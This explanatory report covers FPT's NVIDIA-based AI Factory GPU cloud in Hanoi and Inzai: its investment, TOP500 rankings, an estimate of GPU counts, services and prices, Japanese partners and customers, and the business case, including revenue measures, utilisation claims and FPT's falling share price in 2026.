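# FPT's AI Factory with NVIDIA in Vietnam and Japan

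## What FPT announced in 2024 and what it built

FPT AI Factory is a computing service that the Vietnamese company FPT runs on chips from the American company NVIDIA. Customers use it over the internet to train and run AI models. It has two large installations, one in Hanoi and one in Inzai, near Tokyo. FPT announced a $200 million plan in April 2024 and launched the service in Vietnam and Japan that November. People disagree about whether renting out expensive chips suits a company that makes most of its money writing software for others, and about whether a country gains control of its AI by running it at home on American hardware.

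Thirteen scientists led by Trương Gia Bình, who is still the chairman, founded FPT in 1988 as the Food Processing Technology Company. It moved into selling computers, won one of Vietnam's first four internet licences in 1997, and set up FPT Software in 1999 to write and maintain software for clients abroad. The group reported revenue of $2.66 billion in 2025, with 63% from technology and most of the rest from telecommunications and education, including a private university. Figures from 2026 onward leave out the telecoms arm, in which Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security now holds the controlling stake. Japan is FPT's largest foreign market, with more than $500 million of revenue in 2024.

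### What an AI factory is

"AI factory" is NVIDIA's term for a data centre whose main work is training and running AI models. When FPT and NVIDIA signed their agreement, Hanoi Times' *Nvidia, FPT invest US$200 million in AI factory* noted that the factory would not manufacture hardware.

FPT's two sites use NVIDIA's H100 and H200 GPUs (graphics processing units). Engineers first designed GPUs for computer graphics, but they also suit the many multiplications in a neural network because they carry out thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Both chips belong to NVIDIA's Hopper generation and have the same peak calculation speed, but the H200 can hold a larger model because it has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80.

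A typical server contains eight GPUs and two ordinary processors. Large models need more memory and computing power than one server offers, so operators join many servers into a cluster, using a network fast enough for hundreds of GPUs to work on a single job. Training a large model can occupy a whole cluster for weeks, while inference, or running a finished model to get answers, may need only one GPU. A GPU cloud rents out this equipment over the internet, in small or large amounts, to customers who would rather not buy it. One NVIDIA server with eight H100s sells for roughly $300,000 to $500,000, according to Khánh Vy (2026), in *Mỹ đưa 'báu vật công nghệ mạnh nhất thế giới'*, and delivery can take 36 to 52 weeks.

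### From the memorandum to a working service

FPT and NVIDIA signed a memorandum of understanding in Hanoi on 23 April 2024, as Tri Duc reported in *Vietnam tech giant FPT to invest $200 mln in AI factory* (2024). Such a document usually records intentions and does not bind anyone to a purchase. In its release that day, FPT (2024) made these promises:

- It would invest $200 million in "an AI factory that will serve as a sovereign cloud", equipped with H100 GPUs and NVIDIA's business software.
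- The factory would sell GPU cloud services to corporate customers, and FPT would build its own AI products on it. The release mentioned Vietnam, Japan and Korea as markets.
- FPT, which had just joined NVIDIA's partner network as a Service Delivery Partner, would aim to become a Global Systems Integrator and offer generative AI services to carmakers, manufacturers, banks and insurers.
- FPT's schools and universities would add NVIDIA's courses and reach at least 30,000 students within five years.
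- The two companies would look at bringing NVIDIA's cloud gaming service, GeForce NOW, to Vietnam.

The release did not include the number of GPUs, an opening date, or the period over which FPT would spend the money. Soon afterwards, on 9 May 2024, FPT announced that it had imported its first NVIDIA DGX H100 server, Khánh Vy writes.

In the summer of 2024, Pham Minh Tuan, the chief executive of FPT Software, told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that equipment would go into a Japanese data centre from December and that services would begin in January or February 2025, according to DNHN's *FPT's strategic expansion in Japan* (2024). On 13 November 2024, at an NVIDIA conference in Japan, FPT (2024) "officially announced the launch" of the Japanese service, but only pre-orders opened that day. Customers who signed up early would get cloud credit and first access to some features. In its account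 of the event, NVIDIA wrote that FPT also planned to train more than 1,000 software engineers and consultants in Japan.

About a week later, FPT announced a launch for Vietnam and Japan together, again with pre-orders, and presented its suppliers: the server makers Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and ASUS, the storage makers VAST Data and DDN, and the Japanese IT services company SCSK. FPT now spoke of "thousands" of H200 and H100 GPUs.

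Regular paid operation took some months longer. In February 2025, FPT's managers told analysts that the Japanese site would start in late March, after a slight delay, and that the Vietnamese site would earn revenue in the first quarter (Vietcap, *FPT*, 2025). Revenue from the Vietnamese site was then delayed too. At the shareholders' meeting in April, clients were still testing the service, and FPT expected its first revenue from both sites in the second quarter (Vietcap's note on the meeting, also titled *FPT*, 2025). FPT's 2025 results list the start of operations among the year's highlights.

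FPT announced its next hardware expansion in March 2026, with NVIDIA HGX B300 systems that it described as "available soon". The B300 belongs to the newer Blackwell Ultra generation and has 288 gigabytes of memory, about twice as much as the H200. In a later, undated notice, FPT called the B300 cloud "now officially available", and its subsidiary FPT Software repeated this in *NVIDIA HGX B300 on FPT AI Factory Powers the Next Phase*. Neither notice gives the number or location of the installed chips. They could be outside Hanoi and Inzai, since FPT also listed infrastructure in Malaysia on its page about NVIDIA's 2026 conference.

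In June 2025, FPT was planning three more AI factories within five years, according to Tuoi Tre News. In October 2026, it signed another memorandum, this time with the South Korean company Naver Cloud, to pursue such projects jointly, starting in South Korea, Vietnam and Japan, according to Telecompaper's *Naver Cloud partners Vietnam's FPT on AI factories and GPUaaS in APAC*. The two companies have so far agreed only to discuss planning, development and operation.

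### What the $200 million was for

Press accounts of the $200 million differ. The clearest comes from an interview with Bình in Bloomberg's *Vietnam Tech Champion Accelerates AI Push With Japan Expansion* (2024). FPT alone was paying for the $200 million Vietnamese site. The Japanese site was a separate project, and FPT would share the cost of its first phase, another $200 million, with partners. Bình said FPT was committed to eventually investing as much as $1 billion in AI data centres, but he gave no date.

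Several other reports fit this account. Hạ Chi (2024), in *FPT launches $200 mln AI factory in Japan*, reported "another $200 million" for Japan after the sum for Hanoi. Lao Động's *Launching Vietnam's $200 million artificial intelligence factory* put the estimated cost of the Vietnamese factory alone at $200 million. DNHN reported that Tuan had already called $200 million for Japan an "initial commitment" in August 2024, to be paid out by the end of the year.

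Other reports do not fit this account. Hanoi Times reported that NVIDIA was investing alongside FPT, which Bình later contradicted. The state broadcaster's VOV5 described a single $200 million investment covering both Hanoi and Japan. This mistake is easy to make because FPT itself referred to "its $200-million investment plan" in the release that launched the service in both countries. *FPT AI Factory to unleash growth potential*, a broker's report (Nguyen, 2024), gave $100 million for AI in Japan on one page and $50 million for the Japanese GPU project on another. Bình was speaking for the company that was paying, so there were most likely two projects of about $200 million each. FPT set no period for the Vietnamese investment.

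No figure has come to light for how much of this FPT has spent, and its investment plans give only rough bounds. According to Vietcap, FPT budgeted VND6,000 billion (about $240 million) for its technology business in 2025. That budget covers the AI factories in both countries and new office complexes, but Vietcap does not split the sum. Planned investment across the whole group rose by 69%, or roughly $180 million, which Vietcap attributed mainly to the AI factories. FPT therefore planned to spend a large sum on the factories in 2025, but less than $240 million, and its actual spending may have differed. These sums are large relative to the company's 2024 pre-tax profit, which FPT's *Business performance* puts at VND11,070 billion, or about $440 million at Vietcap's exchange rate.

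In the *Business strategy* chapter of its annual report for 2025, FPT budgets VND4,200 billion for technology in 2026 but, oddly, gives the purpose as expanding offices. The budget table does not mention the AI Factory, although FPT promises further investment in AI computing in the same chapter and the B300 expansion dates from 2026.

### How large the two clusters are

TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the fastest supercomputers whose owners submit a benchmark result, provides better evidence of what FPT built. Both sites entered the list in June 2025. The details below come from TOP500's *FPT AI Factory Japan* and *FPT AI Factory Vietnam*. A petaflop here means a million billion calculations per second.

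| | Japan | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| City | Inzai | Hanoi |
| GPU | H200 | H100 |
| Server maker | HPE | ASUS |
| Cores | 146,304 | 142,240 |
| Benchmark result | 49.85 petaflops | 46.65 petaflops |
| Theoretical peak | 67.44 petaflops | 67.44 petaflops |
| Rank, June 2025 | 36 | 38 |
| Rank, November 2025 | 41 | 43 |
| Rank, June 2026 | 50 | 53 |
| Rank, November 2026 | 56 | not confirmed |

Some press reports list H200 chips at both sites, but the Hanoi entry is for H100s. Both clusters' scores have stayed the same, but their ranks have fallen as faster systems joined the list.

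FPT has spoken only of "thousands" of GPUs, but the number at each site can be estimated from its TOP500 core count. TOP500 counts every CPU core and, for each H100 or H200 GPU, 132 blocks of arithmetic circuits. A server in Japan has two 48-core CPUs and eight GPUs, so it counts as 96 + (8 × 132) = 1,152 cores. A server in Vietnam has two 32-core CPUs and eight GPUs, so it counts as 64 + (8 × 132) = 1,120 cores. Dividing each site's total by its count per server gives exactly 127 servers, or 1,016 GPUs, at each site.

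This is an inference, not a published number, but several things support it. The same calculation gives a whole number of servers, 107, for the H200 cluster of the Vietnamese telecoms company Viettel, which TOP500 ranked 60th in June 2026. FPT's two sites have identical theoretical peaks, as expected if their GPU counts are equal. According to TOP500, the Hanoi benchmark used a table of numbers with 3,225,600 rows and as many columns. It takes up about 83 terabytes, close to the combined memory of 1,016 GPUs with a nominal 80 gigabytes each, and operators normally choose a problem that just about fills the memory. Vietnam Investment Review's *FPT AI factories named among TOP500 world’s fastest supercomputers* also mentions clusters of "over a hundred nodes in each region", a node being a server.

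The two sites have an estimated 1,016 GPUs each, or 2,032 in total, so "thousands" is just about accurate for both together but not for Japan alone. FPT used the word in its release for the Japanese launch, and may have been counting both countries or GPUs it had yet to install. The clusters may also be larger than their benchmark entries, because a run need not use every server and an operator may not want to take them all away from paying customers. The estimate is best treated as a minimum for mid-2025, before any B300s.

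At the prices Khánh Vy quotes, 127 H100 servers would cost between $38 million and $64 million. FPT bought most of its Hanoi machines from ASUS and may have paid less or more. Even so, FPT must either have spent a good part of the $200 million on other things (networking, storage, software, the building, more GPUs) or not yet have spent it.

### What the ranking measures

TOP500 ranks systems using LINPACK, a benchmark that, as VietNamNet explains, measures how many numerical calculations a system performs per second. The system solves one set of linear equations, with more than three million unknowns in Hanoi's case, using 64-bit numbers for high precision. A good score shows that the GPUs exist and work, and that the network lets a thousand of them solve one problem together, which is useful to know about a company new to this business.

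LINPACK doesn't measure much of what an AI customer needs to know. Language models mostly use 16-, 8- or even 4-bit numbers, and their speed depends on different circuits in the chip from the ones LINPACK tests. LINPACK also runs as a single job on all the GPUs, whereas a commercial cloud divides them among many customers. The score doesn't cover price, outages, software quality, or support when a training run fails at night. Entry to the list is voluntary, so a cloud company with far more GPUs may not appear on it.

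*Viet Nam among world's top 15 AI countries for first time* (VGP, 2025), published by Vietnam's government portal, credited the two entries with placing the country among the 15 leading AI nations. TOP500 ranks machines, not countries' abilities in AI, and one of the two machines is in Japan. The top system on the June 2026 list, in Shenzhen, reached 2,198 petaflops, about 44 times the result from Inzai (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026).

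In its *Business strategy*, FPT aims to operate about 10 exaflops, or 10,000 petaflops, in Vietnam between 2026 and 2030. This target counts 8-bit calculations, which the same GPU performs many times faster than the 64-bit ones counted in the Hanoi result. The real increase would therefore be far smaller than the more than 200-fold difference between the two figures.

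## What the AI Factory sells and how it serves Japanese clients

FPT Smart Cloud, the subsidiary that operates the AI Factory, sells its services in layers. Customers can rent the GPUs in Hanoi and Inzai directly or pay for software that FPT runs on them. A company with its own AI engineers may want only the GPUs, while one with few technical staff may want a finished application.

### The layers of the service

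AI Infrastructure is the plain rental of GPUs. The customer brings its data, its model and its code, and FPT looks after the hardware. On a page for Japanese customers, FPT's *NVIDIA HGX B300 GPU*, the company offers four forms of rental:

- A GPU container packages a program with everything it needs to run. It starts in about a minute, which suits short experiments.
- A GPU virtual machine behaves like a separate computer, although several can share one server. FPT recommends it for small and medium-sized jobs.
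- Metal Cloud gives one customer whole servers to itself, by the month.
- A GPU cluster joins several such servers under Kubernetes, free software that spreads containers across many machines and restarts any that fail.

FPT manages the hardware with OpenStack, free software for running a cloud. According to Superuser's *OpenStack delivers efficiency cost savings for powering AI workloads*, FPT uses it to manage 1,000 H100s in Vietnam and 1,000 H200s in Japan, close to the estimate from the TOP500 core counts.

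Customers use AI Studio to adapt existing language models. Few companies train a language model from scratch. It is far cheaper to fine-tune an open model, which means taking a model anyone may download and training it a little further on examples of the work it will do. The customer provides the examples, and FPT runs the training software and the GPUs. Data Hub prepares the examples, Model Fine-Tuning lets customers train the model without programming, Model Testing scores the result, and Model Hub stores each version. Programmers who prefer to write their own code can use AI Notebook.

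AI Inference lets a customer's software send requests over the internet to a model on FPT's servers, which returns the answer. The customer needs no GPU or model of its own. FPT offers more than 20 ready-made models and charges only for active requests, so an idle application costs nothing. Cloud companies usually measure such use in tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words. FPT's price guide gives no rate per token, so it is hard to compare this layer's cost with that of its rivals.

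FPT added three products at an event in Hanoi on 17 October 2026, as reported in GenK's *FPT ra mắt FPT AI EOS, Kubernetes Engine với GPU* (2026). In an interview, VnExpress' *Tổng giám đốc FPT Smart Cloud* (2026), the subsidiary's chief executive, Lê Hồng Việt, explained which companies each one is for:

- AI EOS is for companies with little technical capacity. It coordinates AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of several steps, as "digital workers" in departments such as purchasing, sales and personnel. The customer brings its procedures and connects its existing business software.
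- Token Factory is for companies that have technical staff but no AI specialists. They choose among ready-made models, and FPT operates them.
- Kubernetes Engine with GPUs is for AI companies whose engineers want to build, host and adjust models themselves.

Token Factory and the Kubernetes product seem to extend older layers, since FPT already offered ready-made models through AI Inference and lists managed Kubernetes among its GPU rentals. AI EOS also has a forerunner in AI Agents, a platform for customer service, staff training and internal operations that FPT presented at the 2024 launch, according to CRN Asia's *FPT announces partner ecosystem, launches AI Factory for Vietnam and Japan*. The name Token Factory suggests a charge per token, but neither Vietnamese report gives a price for any of the three products.

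### What it costs

As of May 2026, FPT's price guide listed these starting prices for customers who live outside Vietnam, in dollars per GPU-hour (one GPU for one hour).

| Service | H100 | H200 | Billing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | 2.54 | 6.60 | By the second |
| Container | 2.54 | 6.60 | By the second |
| AI Notebook | 2.54 | not listed | By the second; set-up without a GPU is free |
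| Model Fine-Tuning | 5.50 | 6.60 | By the quarter-hour |
| Interactive Session | 5.50 | 6.60 | By the quarter-hour |

FPT's *Rent high-end GPUs* lists a container with eight H100s at $20.32 an hour, exactly eight times the single-GPU price. Customers who want a dedicated cluster or reserved capacity have to ask for a quote.

The H100 price applies to Southeast Asia and the H200 price to Japan, so renting a GPU in Japan costs 2.6 times as much. The better chip accounts for only part of the difference, since Amazon charges just 15% more for an H200 than for an H100 in FPT's own comparison of providers. Much of the difference probably comes from the location, and FPT names electricity, taxes and GPU supply as reasons why prices vary by region. Japanese companies that insist on keeping their data in Japan therefore pay considerably more.

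FPT advertises savings of 70% against the large cloud companies, but the prices in its own guide show smaller savings. The guide lists an H100 at about $4.10 an hour from Google, $6.88 from Amazon and $6.98 from Microsoft. FPT's price of $2.54 is between 38% and 64% lower. Its H200 is only 17% cheaper than Amazon's. Smaller specialists' prices are much closer to FPT's, with Lambda Labs starting at $2.49.

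### One job from start to finish

This example is an illustration. The company is invented, and the costs use FPT's list prices.

A pump manufacturer near Nagoya wants to let its repair technicians ask questions about its 30 years of manuals and fault reports. It chooses FPT's Japanese region, so its files go to the data centre in Inzai. FPT keeps data in the region the customer uses, although the exact terms depend on the contract.

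FPT's engineers join at the start because the documents need cleaning. They turn scanned pages into text and remove duplicates and outdated instructions. They and the technicians then write several thousand sample questions with correct answers. Most of these go into Data Hub for training, and the engineers keep the rest for testing.

The manufacturer then picks an open model with 27 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Model Fine-Tuning trains it on eight H200s for ten hours, or 80 GPU-hours, which costs $528. Model Testing scores its answers to the questions the engineers kept back, and Model Hub stores the best version.

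Fine-tuning works well for teaching a model the company's vocabulary and the format of its answers. It is less reliable for thousands of exact figures, such as the right pressure for each pump, so the engineers add retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a technician asks a question, a search program finds the relevant pages in the manuals and passes them to the model with the question. Staff can then correct a manual without retraining the model.

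At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 54 gigabytes, so it fits on a single H200. Renting that GPU day and night for 30 days costs 24 × 30 × $6.60 = $4,752. If the technicians ask only a few questions a day, running the model through AI Inference, which charges per request, may well be cheaper.

Finally, FPT's engineers connect the assistant to the software the manufacturer uses to plan repairs. The list prices cover none of the engineers' work. FPT's revenue per IT employee averaged $3,761 a month in 2025, according to *LONG-TERM MOTIVATION FROM AI TRENDS* (Nguyen, 2026), an analysis for the broker FPT Securities. As a rough estimate, three engineers working for four months at that rate would bring in about $45,000, which is more than nine months' rent for the GPU. The rate for a Japanese client could be higher, since the average covers all of FPT's markets.

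Storing the files in Inzai does not by itself separate them from other customers' files. Nanos, Nishball and Patel tested the service in November 2025 and reviewed it in *FPT CLOUD* for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They found a well-configured cluster and some of the best monitoring screens they had seen, but also poor storage performance and "serious security issues". FPT had not correctly set the keys that should divide the network between customers, and the testers could see every other customer's connection points. This doesn't mean they could read anyone's files, but customers on a shared cloud should not be visible to one another. The reviewers withheld their silver rating because of this problem. Their April 2026 update does not mention a fix, or which of the two sites they tested.

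### FPT's place in the Japanese market

FPT set up its Japanese subsidiary in 2005. FPT (2024) reported that by November 2024 it had more than 3,500 employees at 17 offices and innovation hubs in Japan, and nearly 15,000 people worldwide working for the Japanese market. Most of them are outside Japan, so a contract like the pump manufacturer's would have to specify whether engineers in Vietnam may open documents stored in Inzai.

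FPT's revenue from Japan grew by 25% in 2025, to VND15,453 billion (roughly $600 million), according to Nguyen. That was 22% of the group's total revenue and almost 44% of its revenue from IT services abroad.

Much of this demand exists because Japan is short of programmers. Many Japanese companies still depend on poorly documented systems that are decades old, and the engineers who understand them are close to retirement. Nguyen cites forecasts from Japan's economy ministry (METI) and Mizuho that the country will be short of between 164,000 and 787,000 IT workers in 2030, depending on how fast demand grows. Vietnam's leading IT universities offer courses for the Japanese market. India's much larger outsourcing companies have made little headway in Japan, partly because few of their engineers speak Japanese.

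FPT's position is weaker than its revenue suggests. Japanese companies prefer Japanese suppliers, and Hitachi, NTT and NEC win most of the contracts with large enterprises and the public sector. These groups deal with the client, while FPT often does the technical work as their subcontractor, on smaller contracts and with less control over the price. Nguyen sees the effect most clearly in finance. Banks and insurers provide about 9% of FPT's revenue, compared with 16% to 35% at six international competitors.

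The supplier that designs a client's system usually strongly influences which cloud it runs on, so an FPT team that writes code under Hitachi or NTT may have little chance to recommend the AI Factory's GPUs. FPT is trying to get closer to large clients. In April 2026 Toshikazu Nambu, an executive director of a research and innovation programme at Japan's Cabinet Office, joined FPT's board, and Nguyen expects Nambu's contacts to help the company bid for large projects. FPT can already approach smaller Japanese companies more easily, as they increasingly look abroad for help.

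### The Japanese company and its shareholders

FPT can also reach large clients through well-connected shareholders. It established FPT Smart Cloud Japan in November 2024 to offer the service there. In December it signed a memorandum with SBI Holdings, a Japanese group that sells securities, banking and insurance services mainly online. SBI planned to take up to 35% of the new company, and FPT expected to complete the contract by the end of January 2025.

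The final deal, in April 2025, added the trading house Sumitomo Corporation as a third partner. Sumitomo and SBI would each own 20%, and FPT's Japanese holding company would keep 60%, according to FX News Group's *SBI Holdings, FPT Corporation, and Sumitomo Corporation partner on AI tech*. FPT kept control, and its partners took on part of the cost of an expensive site.

FPT contributes the technology and, as SBI emphasised in its announcement, a stable supply of GPUs through its partnership with NVIDIA. SBI contributes money and will work with FPT and Sumitomo on AI products for corporate customers. SBI's own bank, brokerage and insurance businesses could also become customers in the industry where FPT is weak, although SBI has not promised to use the service. Sumitomo's role is less clear, because the announcement mentions joint research and development but nothing that Sumitomo alone will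 supply. It may help most by making introductions, since a trading house does business with companies in many industries.

Sumitomo's group also includes SCSK, which was one of FPT's partners at the 2024 launch but is not one of the three shareholders. SCSK's managing executive officer, Masaki Komine, told CRN Asia that the company wanted to apply its knowledge of AI infrastructure and its long experience of running systems to customers' problems. That would make SCSK useful as an operator and as a route to Japanese clients. Komine hoped for long-term cooperation but did not describe a contract or a division of work.

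FPT is still looking for Japanese partners. In November 2026, Bình proposed in Tokyo that Vietnam and Japan build infrastructure together while each keeps its own data, according to GenK's *FPT mang bài toán “AI chủ quyền” tới Tokyo* (2026).

### Who uses the service

The best-documented customer is Chimes AI, a Taiwanese start-up whose program Tukey monitors factory equipment for signs of failure. Chimes AI recently added a language model that explains each warning, searches the maintenance records and suggests what to do. According to Báo Đầu Tư's *Startup Đài Loan tăng tốc suy luận AI* (2026), the company moved this work to H100s at FPT, where it runs the open model Qwen3.6-27B with RAG, much as in the pump manufacturer's case. In a test with inputs of about 2,000 tokens, the time for a complete answer fell from 9.54 seconds to 3.28.

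The companies supplied these figures themselves, but they are specific enough to show real use of the GPU rental. We can't conclude from them that FPT is faster than other clouds, because Chimes AI compared the H100s with its previous GPUs, which the article does not identify. An H100 rented elsewhere might have done just as well. Chimes AI's other figures, such as an accuracy of more than 90% in detecting faults, describe its own software.

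On its Japanese product page, FPT names only one customer, LandingAI, an American company that makes image-analysis software. LandingAI's chief executive, Dan Maloney, credits the AI Factory with shorter development cycles, more stable operation and lower costs, but gives no figures. His praise is less independent than it looks, because FPT made a strategic investment in LandingAI in 2023, according to Nguyen's list of FPT's overseas deals.

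No Japanese client appears to have been named publicly. That is weak evidence of a lack of business, because companies often keep their suppliers confidential, and a client of Hitachi or NTT might not advertise FPT's part in the work. Without named clients, however, the case for the service in Japan rests on FPT's own account and its partners' willingness to invest.

Japanese government subsidies could bring FPT some customers. The GENIAC programme pays for computing used by AI model developers, and METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026) announced the programme's fourth round in June 2026. FPT advertises a "Special Support Program for GENIAC" on its Japanese page but gives no details. If a developer in the programme rented GPUs from FPT, part of the subsidy would reach FPT indirectly, but it is not known whether any has.

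In March 2026, FPT reported that the AI Factory had provided 43 services to more than 18,000 engineers, scientists and business users. The Japanese page lists only ten products, so the 43 presumably include variants or services sold elsewhere. The 18,000 are individual users, and dozens may work for the same company. Some may never have paid, because new users get $100 of credit when they log in, and FPT offers researchers and teachers up to $1,000. FPT's entire cloud business, which also rents out ordinary computing, had more than 3,000 clients in 15 countries, according to OpenInfra Foundation's *Meet FPT Smart Cloud*. The AI Factory therefore probably has between a few hundred and a few thousand paying corporate clients.

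## Whether the AI Factory is a sound business for an outsourcing company

FPT has long sold much of its software work under time-and-materials contracts, in which clients pay for the hours each person works, so revenue grows as FPT adds programmers. AI threatens that revenue because a programmer who finishes a job in half the time bills half the hours. FPT's managers conclude that the company should own AI computing capacity and sell finished AI systems. Sceptics doubt that a modest GPU rental business can replace the outsourcing revenue FPT may lose.

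### FPT's argument

FPT calls its plan "AI-First" and describes it in its annual report for 2025 as a change from delivering IT services to running a platform with AI in every product and internal process. At the shareholders' meeting in April 2026, Bình said that every business "must become AI-driven to survive and grow". FPT (2026) argued in its account of the meeting that controlling the whole chain, from computing to applications, improves margins and helps it carry out large projects. If FPT owns the GPUs, it keeps money that would otherwise go to Amazon or Microsoft, and it can offer a client the machines, the model and the engineers in one contract.

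FPT's engineers deliver their part of this offer using FleziPT, a collection of tools, working methods and AI agents for building clients' systems. In the first half of 2026, FPT sold it to an unnamed large materials manufacturer in a "multi-million-dollar" contract. FPT had already signed a $256 million contract with an Asian energy company, FPT's first large project to rebuild a client's operations around AI.

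In its half-year results, FPT (2026) reported that both AI Factory clusters had passed 90% utilisation and become profitable in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue from AI and data analytics rose 55% to VND2,915 billion (about $111 million at 26,300 dong to the dollar) in the first nine months, according to Phương Vy (2026), in *'Cỗ máy AI' của FPT bắt đầu kiếm ra tiền*.

FPT is also changing how it charges. Ngọc Ly (2026), in *Cổ phiếu FPT "phá đáy" hơn 3 năm*, cites Vietcap's notes on an investor meeting, which show that time-and-materials contracts fell from 64% of FPT's Japanese revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 55% in the third. FPT expects their share to fall to 50% in the fourth. Under the fixed-price and fixed-capacity contracts replacing them, the client pays an agreed sum, so FPT keeps the saving if AI lets a smaller team do the work. Managers think fixed-capacity projects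 could add five percentage points to the gross margin on overseas IT. They also raised prices by an average of 9% for 55 clients who pay in yen.

Some brokers accept the argument. ASEANSC's *From a Global IT Services Provider to an AI & High-Value Technology* (2026) presented the AI Factory as part of FPT's shift away from growing by hiring. Techcom Securities' *Initiation Report* described FPT as going from a victim of AI disruption to a supplier of AI solutions.

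### The doubts

The most direct threat is coding agents, AI programs that write, test and correct software. Nguyen finds that demand for basic programming, testing and repetitive work is already declining. One such agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, can analyse and restructure programs in COBOL, a language from the late 1950s that many banks still use. Modernising such a system used to take years and may now take a few quarters, which leaves the outsourcer with less work and less power over the price. Old systems are a large source of FPT's work in Japan.

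The same trend affects FPT's schools. Nguyen expects pre-tax profit from education to fall by 13% in 2026, partly because slower demand for IT staff makes the courses less attractive and partly because of competition from public universities.

Renting out GPUs exposes FPT to a different risk, falling prices. An H100 in Hanoi does the same calculations as one anywhere else, so customers can easily compare prices. Viettel also offers H200s in Vietnam, according to Báo Đầu Tư's *Viettel Cloud AI-Native* (2026). When NVIDIA releases a faster chip, owners of older ones usually have to charge less to keep their customers. FPT can buy newer chips, as it is doing with the B300, but it may then be investing again before it has recovered the cost of the old ones.

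Demand for AI work may also be less steady than FPT hopes. The broker MB Securities (MBS) observed that clients had moved money from ordinary IT to AI over two quarters, but that many then cut their AI spending sharply after problems with security, performance and stability (Ngọc Ly, 2026, *FPT mất gần một nửa vốn hóa từ đầu năm*). MBS still thought FPT was adapting as quickly as global software companies and faster than rivals of its size in Japan.

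VCBS, another broker, had expected the AI Factory to lift FPT's overseas outsourcing revenue, but growth slowed to about 10% in the third quarter of 2025. This was a rather weak test, since the service had only just begun to earn money. Overseas growth recovered to 13.4% in the first half of 2026, though nothing links the recovery to the GPUs.

### Why the shares fell

FPT's shares closed at VND45,000 on 20 November 2026, close to their lowest price in three and a half years. Ngọc Ly calculates a loss of nearly 48% since the end of 2025. The fall had accelerated, with the price still at VND57,800 on 21 October (VnExpress, *FPT báo lãi kỷ lục*, 2026). The shares had earlier peaked at more than VND118,000 (Lê, *Cổ phiếu FPT tiếp tục thủng đáy, giảm gần 60% từ đỉnh*, 2026).

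Between 8 June and 19 November, FPT's shares fell by about 31%, after adjustment for a bonus share issue. Vietnam's main share index fell by about 6%, so a weak stock market explains only a small part of the drop. FPT's pre-tax profit for the first ten months of the year rose by 16.8%, to VND9,954 billion. Investors were therefore paying only about eight times annual profit for the company, compared with 13 times in June, which suggests that they expect harder years ahead.

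Quảng Định (2026), in *Vì sao cổ phiếu FPT bị bán ròng?*, attributes the selling by foreign investors to the growth of AI companies, which take work from software outsourcers, and compares it with two years of withdrawals from India. The broker Rồng Việt Securities also linked the fall in technology shares to AI. MBS pointed to more immediate problems:

- The yen has weakened, so Japanese revenue is worth less in dong.
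- FPT is paying to test models from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and to retrain its staff.
- It must keep separate workforces for old and new kinds of contract until 2027.
- Long negotiations over higher prices delayed some Japanese contracts by about a quarter.

The share price is evidence that investors doubt the outsourcing business and have little confidence that AI services will quickly replace lost work. It doesn't show that the GPU rental is failing, because none of the explanations above concerns the AI Factory's own performance.

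Brokers' opinions also call for some caution, because brokers earn commission when clients trade and their analysts depend on companies' managers for information. FPT owns 17.6% of FPT Securities, where Nguyen works, according to Techcom Securities. Nguyen recommended buying FPT's shares in June. So did ACBS's *FPT Update* (2026) in August, although it cut its target price by 17%. UBS's *Research Disclosures & Disclaimers* shows that UBS moved from "Neutral" to "Buy" in March and had a target of VND88,000 in September, almost double the November price. Vietcap was more reserved in November, according to Báo Đầu Tư's *FPT đối mặt áp lực biên lợi nhuận* (2026). It saw little basis for forecasting profits beyond 2027, because nobody yet knows how many Japanese clients will accept higher prices or how quickly AI projects will go ahead.

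### What counts as AI revenue

FPT and its analysts use three different measures of AI revenue, and none of them isolates the AI Factory.

| Measure | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first | 27% of overseas IT revenue expected for 2026, roughly $400 million | AI projects and data analytics, but also business-process outsourcing, system operation and fixed-capacity projects that use AI |
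| AI and data analytics | VND2,915 billion ($111 million) in the first nine months of 2026 | Services for overseas clients |
| AI and cloud | VND913 billion ($35 million) in 2025 | AI and cloud products, probably including ordinary cloud computing |

The AI-first measure is the easiest to increase without finding new business, because an existing project can enter the category when FPT gives the team AI tools and changes the contract to fixed capacity. AI-first work rose from 10% to 35% of Japanese revenue between the first and third quarters of 2026, but some of that growth may have come from existing projects.

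The VND2,915 billion figure is narrower, but it is still a poor measure of GPU rental. FPT lists AI and data analytics among its digital transformation services abroad, which are largely consulting and engineering, while ACBS places the AI factories' profits in the domestic IT business. Most of the 55% growth therefore probably came from the work of FPT's engineers and could have happened without the two clusters.

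FPT's AI and cloud revenue is the closest measure of the AI Factory's sales. Techcom Securities reports that this revenue grew by 48.4% in 2025, which implies an increase from about VND615 billion to VND913 billion. If FPT's older cloud products earned the same as before, the AI Factory added about VND298 billion, or $11 million, in its first year of paid operation. It could have earned more if revenue from the older products fell or if FPT counts Japanese rentals elsewhere.

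The profits are also small so far. ACBS calls them "initial modest profits" and says they came mainly from the Vietnamese cluster. Pre-tax profit from all domestic IT services doubled in the first half of 2026, to VND308 billion. Even if the AI Factory had produced the whole increase of about VND154 billion, that would be less than 3% of the group's pre-tax profit for the half-year. FPT attributes the increase mainly to software and technology services for private companies and the public sector.

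### How full the clusters are

FPT's utilisation figures rose quickly in 2026:

| Date | Figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| April | About 70% "capacity", reached in 2025 | FPT, at its shareholders' meeting |
| May | About 70% | FPT Software |
| July | More than 90% at both sites | FPT, in its half-year results |
| November | 95% in the first nine months | Vietcap, after meeting FPT's managers |

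Minh Quân (2026), in *FPT Has More Vietnamese Data, but Revenue Comes Later*, quotes the May figure together with a total of 1.1 trillion tokens processed. FPT had given the same total in April as a result for 2025, so FPT Software was probably repeating its 2025 numbers in May.

This would also resolve a contradiction. If the clusters were 70% full from January to May, averaging 95% over nine months would have required (9 × 95 − 5 × 70) ÷ 4, or about 126%, from June to September, which is impossible. Either the May figure described 2025, or the 95% is a peak and not an average, or the two figures measure different things.

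None of these statements defines utilisation, and the definition could change the result a great deal. If a customer reserves 100 servers for a month but trains a model on them for only ten days, utilisation is 100% measured by rental contracts but about 33% measured by the time the GPUs spend calculating. The first measure is more useful to investors for estimating revenue, provided that the customer pays. FPT might also be including its own research and free trials, which use the servers but bring in no cash.

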